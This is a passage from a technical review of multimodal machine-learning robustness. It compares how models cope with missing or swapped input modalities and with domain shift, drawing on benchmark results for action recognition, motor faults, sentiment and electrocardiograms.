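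McKinzie and colleagues likened their results to effective robustness. They plotted each model's worst-case score $R$ against its average $P$ and found that their combined remedies raised $R$ above the trend. The trend is loose, with a correlation of 0.66 between $P$ and $R$ for the seven ordinary AudioSet models. Some of that correlation is automatic because the worst score is included in the average.

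### Nine methods under five conditions

The most direct evidence comes from Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*. Domain generalisation means training in some settings and testing in one that was absent from training. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on six datasets covering action recognition, motor faults and sentiment, and compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods. They gave every method the same encoders, the same tuning budget and no access to the test setting. Under these rules, the specialised methods were only slightly better than ordinary training. (Their benchmark is called MMDG-Bench. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMDG-Bench*, describe a different one with the same name, which covers action recognition and faked faces.)

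Dong and colleagues tested corrupted and missing inputs mainly on HAC, a set of clips in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform seven actions. Each model was trained on two of these groups and tested on the third. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three choices of test group.

| Method | Clean | Wind noise on sound | Blurred video | No sound | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
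| MOOSA | 70.95 | 69.38 | 62.22 | 69.57 | 29.39 |
| SimMMDG | 70.81 | 70.90 | 57.99 | 70.48 | 29.15 |
| MBCD | 70.17 | 68.51 | 61.96 | 69.85 | 32.66 |
| JAT | 69.75 | 66.84 | 57.59 | 67.13 | 27.67 |
| CMRF | 69.35 | 65.13 | 59.43 | 66.15 | 32.85 |
| Ordinary training | 68.93 | 68.16 | 60.14 | 67.10 | 28.54 |
| RNA-Net | 68.75 | 66.22 | 60.15 | 67.60 | 25.85 |
| GMP | 68.72 | 66.70 | 60.75 | 68.24 | 29.16 |
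| NEL | 67.94 | 65.33 | 56.75 | 66.67 | 24.01 |

The ranking changes a lot under blur. SimMMDG falls from second to seventh and GMP rises from eighth to third. MOOSA stays first, although the paper describes it as rising to first place. Chance explains some of the movement, because the clean scores span only 3 points and repeated runs of one method typically vary by 1 to 2. SimMMDG's fall is harder to attribute to chance, since it ranked first or second on clean data in all three runs.

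These scores allow a rough test of whether one kind of robustness predicts another. The correlations below compare how the nine methods rank in different columns.

| Conditions compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Wind noise and no sound | 0.83 |
| Clean and wind noise | 0.77 |
| Clean and no sound | 0.60 |
| Blurred video and no video | 0.57 |
| Clean and no video | 0.53 |
| Clean and blurred video | 0.35 |
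| No sound and no video | 0.23 |

Methods that cope with noisy sound also tend to cope with missing sound, which makes sense because both tests reward a model that can rely on the video. But coping with missing sound is only weak evidence that a method will cope with missing video. Robustness to missing modalities doesn't seem to be a single property here, so it is unlikely to predict robustness to other shifts in general.

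Nine methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.5 across nine methods has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, while a sample of 78, the number of standard models in the ImageNet study, would narrow it to between 0.31 and 0.65. These scores also can't be used to fit the baseline for measuring effective robustness, because the clean scores are too close together, eight of the nine methods were designed to improve robustness, and clean accuracy explains only 13 percent of the variance in scores under blur.

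#### How much of the loss is mismatch?

In Dong and colleagues' tests, removing the video lowers every method's score by 36 to 44 points. For the ordinary two-input model, almost all of the 40-point drop is information loss. It scored 28.54 without its video, while a model they trained on sound alone scored 28.51, even with a stronger sound encoder. The same is true of missing sound, where the two-input model scored 67.10 and a video-only model 66.75. These comparisons suggest a different reading from the paper's conclusion that current methods are highly vulnerable to sensor failure.

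Results look quite different for motor faults, where Dong and colleagues trained each model on vibration and sound at one motor speed and tested it at another. MBCD was the most accurate method with both inputs (63.3 percent) and by far the best without vibration (53.1 percent). Without sound it scored 16.2 percent, no better than guessing among six conditions, although its training includes a form of modality dropout. RNA-Net showed the reverse pattern, scoring 67.6 percent without sound and 16.1 percent without vibration. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between the two removal tests is −0.60. This correlation comes from a single pair of speeds, but a simple explanation would be that a model that depends less on one input often depends more on the other.

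### When a new domain and a missing input coincide

A hospital that installs a model from elsewhere may have different patients and lack one of the tests the model was trained with. The harms from these two changes can't always be added together, because the changes sometimes interact. Removing the sound raised accuracy for eight of the nine methods when the models were trained on animals and cartoons and tested on humans, but lowered it for all nine when animals or cartoons were the test group.

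The reversal is even clearer for text. Sentiment models usually depend heavily on words, but when Dong and colleagues trained them on English clips and tested them on Chinese ones, removing the text raised accuracy by up to 3.3 points for eight methods and left the ninth unchanged. Accuracy could also rise if a model chose the more common label more often, so the result doesn't prove that the sound and video carried the sentiment across languages. But a removal test on English clips alone would have given the wrong idea of how removing text affects accuracy on Chinese clips.

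#### The cross-site test in MuteBench

Zheng and colleagues tested the two changes together on electrocardiograms. They trained three models on complete recordings from one collection, PTB-XL, then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on complete recordings from a second collection, Chapman-Shaoxing. They removed data only at test time. The table compares the resulting drops in AUROC with those of models trained and tested on Chapman-Shaoxing in the main benchmark.

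| Model | Half the leads missing, moved | Half the leads missing, in-site | Half of each lead missing, moved | Half of each lead missing, in-site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| ShaSpec | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.058 |

With whole leads missing, each moved model loses more than its in-site counterpart, but this comparison can't show that a change of site makes missing leads more harmful. The moved models had trained on complete recordings, so their drops include a mismatch penalty, while the in-site drops come from anticipated missingness and include little or no such penalty. That difference could account for the moved models' larger drops even if the change of site had no effect.

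The starting scores also differ. On complete recordings, CLIMB scored 0.832 after the move and 0.786 in-site, whereas ShaSpec scored 0.766 and 0.850. A frozen network with a new final layer is a different model from one whose layers were all trained on the second collection.

#### A two-by-two design

To measure the interaction, a tester needs one model in four conditions: at home and in the new domain, each with all inputs and with some removed. Let $p_d(M_E; M_T)$ be the score in domain $d$, with $A$ the full set of modalities and $S$ those that remain. The interaction is the extra cost of removal in the new domain:

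$$I = \big[p_{\text{new}}(A;A)-p_{\text{new}}(S;A)\big]-\big[p_{\text{home}}(A;A)-p_{\text{home}}(S;A)\big].$$

A baseline trained on the reduced inputs in the source domain and tested in both domains shows whether the extra drop in performance comes from lost information or from the mismatch between training and test inputs. For the electrocardiograms, the tester would train on complete PTB-XL recordings, fit a final layer for each collection in the same way, and remove the same leads from both test sets. A second set of models trained with missing leads would show whether preparing for missing data at one site still helps at another.

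In *MER-DG*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) come close to this design. They trained models to recognise actions from video and sound in some kitchens and tested them in others. They also detached each encoder from the trained model and tested it alone, and trained separate single-input models for comparison.

| Accuracy | Both inputs | Detached video encoder | Video-only model | Detached sound encoder | Sound-only model |
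|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kitchens | 77.21 | 73.28 | 76.45 | 52.49 | 55.37 |
| New kitchens | 59.09 | 56.53 | 59.46 | 42.32 | 44.17 |

Switching from both inputs to the sound encoder alone lowers accuracy by 24.7 points in familiar kitchens and 16.8 in new ones, so the interaction is −8.0. Most of that arises because the model starts from a lower accuracy in new kitchens. It keeps 68 percent of its full score in familiar kitchens and a similar 72 percent in new ones. A report on interactions should therefore give both points and shares. The mismatch penalties are also similar in the two settings. With only the video encoder, they are 3.2 points in familiar kitchens and 2.9 in new ones, and with only the sound encoder, they are 2.9 and 1.9.

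However, losing an input in use lowers accuracy more than detaching an encoder does. When Yarici and AlRegib kept the whole model and set the sound encoder's output to zero, accuracy in new kitchens fell to 48.15, which is 11.3 points below the video-only model's 59.46. That gap is almost four times the one for the detached encoder, so most of the harm evidently arises where the model combines its inputs. They did not run this test in familiar kitchens.

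### Shortcuts as a shared cause

If the same training flaw made models fragile to both modality mismatch and other shifts, mismatch tests could detect it early. A likely candidate is reliance on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

Multimodal reward models score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Zichao Li and colleagues (2025) found that these models often take a shortcut, judging answers from patterns in the text alone, and generalise poorly to new data as a result. They addressed this by giving more weight to training examples that push the model to use both inputs.

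A shortcut of this kind would make a removal test misleading. For example, suppose two hypothetical models pick the better of two descriptions of an image. Model C uses only the wording, which points to the right answer 90 percent of the time in the training data and 50 percent elsewhere. Model D compares the description with the image and is right 85 percent of the time everywhere.

| | Familiar data | Image removed | New data |
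|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Model D | 85 | 50 | 85 |

C never uses the image, so it looks perfectly robust when the image is missing but fails on new data. A tester who relied on mismatch robustness here would choose the wrong model. Removing the text as well would show that C depends on wording, but D also needs the text, so the tester would still have to try new data to tell them apart.

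Yarici and AlRegib describe another shortcut, which they call fusion overfitting. In a quiet kitchen, the sound of chopping coincides exactly with the visible movement of the knife. A model trained there may learn features that help only in combination. Background noise in a busier kitchen and a missing input both disrupt that combination, so a model that relies on this shortcut should be fragile to both changes.

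Their remedy is to keep each encoder's features varied, so that training doesn't discard those that are useful on their own. They measure variety by entropy, which for normally distributed features depends on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\log\det\Sigma = 2\sum_{d}\log\sigma_d + \log\det C,$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of feature $d$ and $C$ is the correlation matrix. One term in the training loss keeps every $\sigma_d$ from falling too low, and another discourages features from duplicating each other.

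| Accuracy in new kitchens | Both inputs | Sound set to zero | Video set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 59.09 | 48.15 | 38.47 |
| With entropy terms | 62.82 | 54.27 | 43.18 |

A remedy designed for new domains thus also helped with missing inputs. It gained 6.1 points without sound, compared with 3.7 points with both inputs, so the drop from removing sound shrank by 2.4 points. Measured against the single-input models, the mismatch penalty fell from 11.3 to 5.2 points without sound and from 5.7 to 1.0 without video.

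The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. If fusion made features specific to a kitchen, a classifier should identify the kitchen more easily from them, but its accuracy rose only from 81.9 to 82.7 percent for video and from 65.4 to 67.1 percent for sound. The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. On HAC, the entropy terms raised accuracy from 63.7 to 71.4 percent, but Dong and colleagues reached 68.9 percent by tuning ordinary training with the same types of encoder. The gain in new kitchens looks more reliable, since the two papers' baselines for that test differ by less than a percentage point.

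### Other remedies mostly stay in their lane

Dong and colleagues applied dropout training, the standard remedy for missing inputs, to the ordinary HAC model to test whether it also helps in new domains.

| Accuracy on unseen groups | Both inputs | No sound | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.93 | 67.10 | 28.54 |
| With dropout training | 68.88 | 68.17 | 32.68 |

The model improved when an input was missing, but it did no better on unseen groups when it had both inputs. Scores varied by about 1.6 points between runs, so a small effect in either direction could have been missed. The gain without video shows that the sound-only baseline had not learned all it could from sound, and that slightly more of the ordinary model's loss was avoidable than the baseline suggested.

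McKinzie and colleagues tried the reverse, applying WiseFT, a remedy for distribution shift, to modality mismatch. WiseFT averages a fine-tuned model's weights with those of an earlier version, and had made image classifiers more robust to new data. They mixed three parts fine-tuned weights with one part from a model whose encoders had stayed frozen while its classifier trained. The table shows mean average precision on AudioSet, averaged over training sets.

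| Model | Overall average | Overall worst case | Worst case, inputs removed | Worst case, inputs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoders | 28.0 | 15.0 | 24.0 | 13.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 29.9 | 13.8 | 23.6 | 13.0 |
| Weights averaged | 29.5 | 13.5 | 24.5 | 12.0 |

Averaging helped slightly when inputs were missing and hurt slightly when they were swapped, so the overall worst case hardly changed, ending up below that of both models being averaged. The original technique draws on an earlier model that can already classify the new images reasonably well. Here, neither classifier had trained on the swapped-in modality, and averaging two models doesn't add an ability that both lack. When the fine-tuned model had first learned from the other modalities through self-distillation, averaging raised its overall worst case from 21.9 to 22.8.

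On Kinetics-400, freezing the encoders instead of fine-tuning them raised the overall worst case from 6.1 to 17.0 but lowered the overall average by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on a few modalities seems to damage what the encoders had learned about the others.

Broader training data is the most promising remedy for other shifts. Taori and colleagues found it to be the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, though it didn't always work. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training improved by 8.5 points on kitchen videos, 7.4 on HAC and 27.3 on motor faults when it used more than one domain. Switching to the best specialised method added only 5.1, 2.0 and 8.3 points respectively. It is still unclear whether broader data also reduces the mismatch penalty. A simple test would be to remove the same inputs from single-domain and multi-domain models and compare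 each with its own reduced-input baseline.

### One more shift, or a separate test?

Modality mismatch can reasonably be treated as one more distribution shift. It fits the formal definition, and the same shortcut can make a model vulnerable to both a missing microphone and a noisy kitchen. New domains and missing inputs also tend to occur together. A team that tests removing an input only on familiar data may not learn whether that input helps or hurts after deployment, as the results on the Chinese sentiment clips showed.

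But mismatch differs from other shifts in ways that a general shift test would miss. Part of the drop comes from lost information, and measuring that part requires a baseline model that uses only the remaining inputs. A system can often detect a dead camera and switch to that baseline, whereas a new accent comes with no such signal and usually no replacement model. The tester can also remove an input from the same examples that the model has processed in full, which isolates the effect far better than comparing results from two hospitals.

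The measurements also support separate tests. If the effect of losing sound barely predicts the effect of losing video on the same clips, a single robustness score is unlikely to cover both, and even less likely to cover a new domain. It makes sense to keep the removal tests and their baselines, and to repeat them on data from each new domain. The repeat needs no new training if the baselines already exist, and it is the only one of these tests that can reveal an interaction between losing a modality and changing domain.
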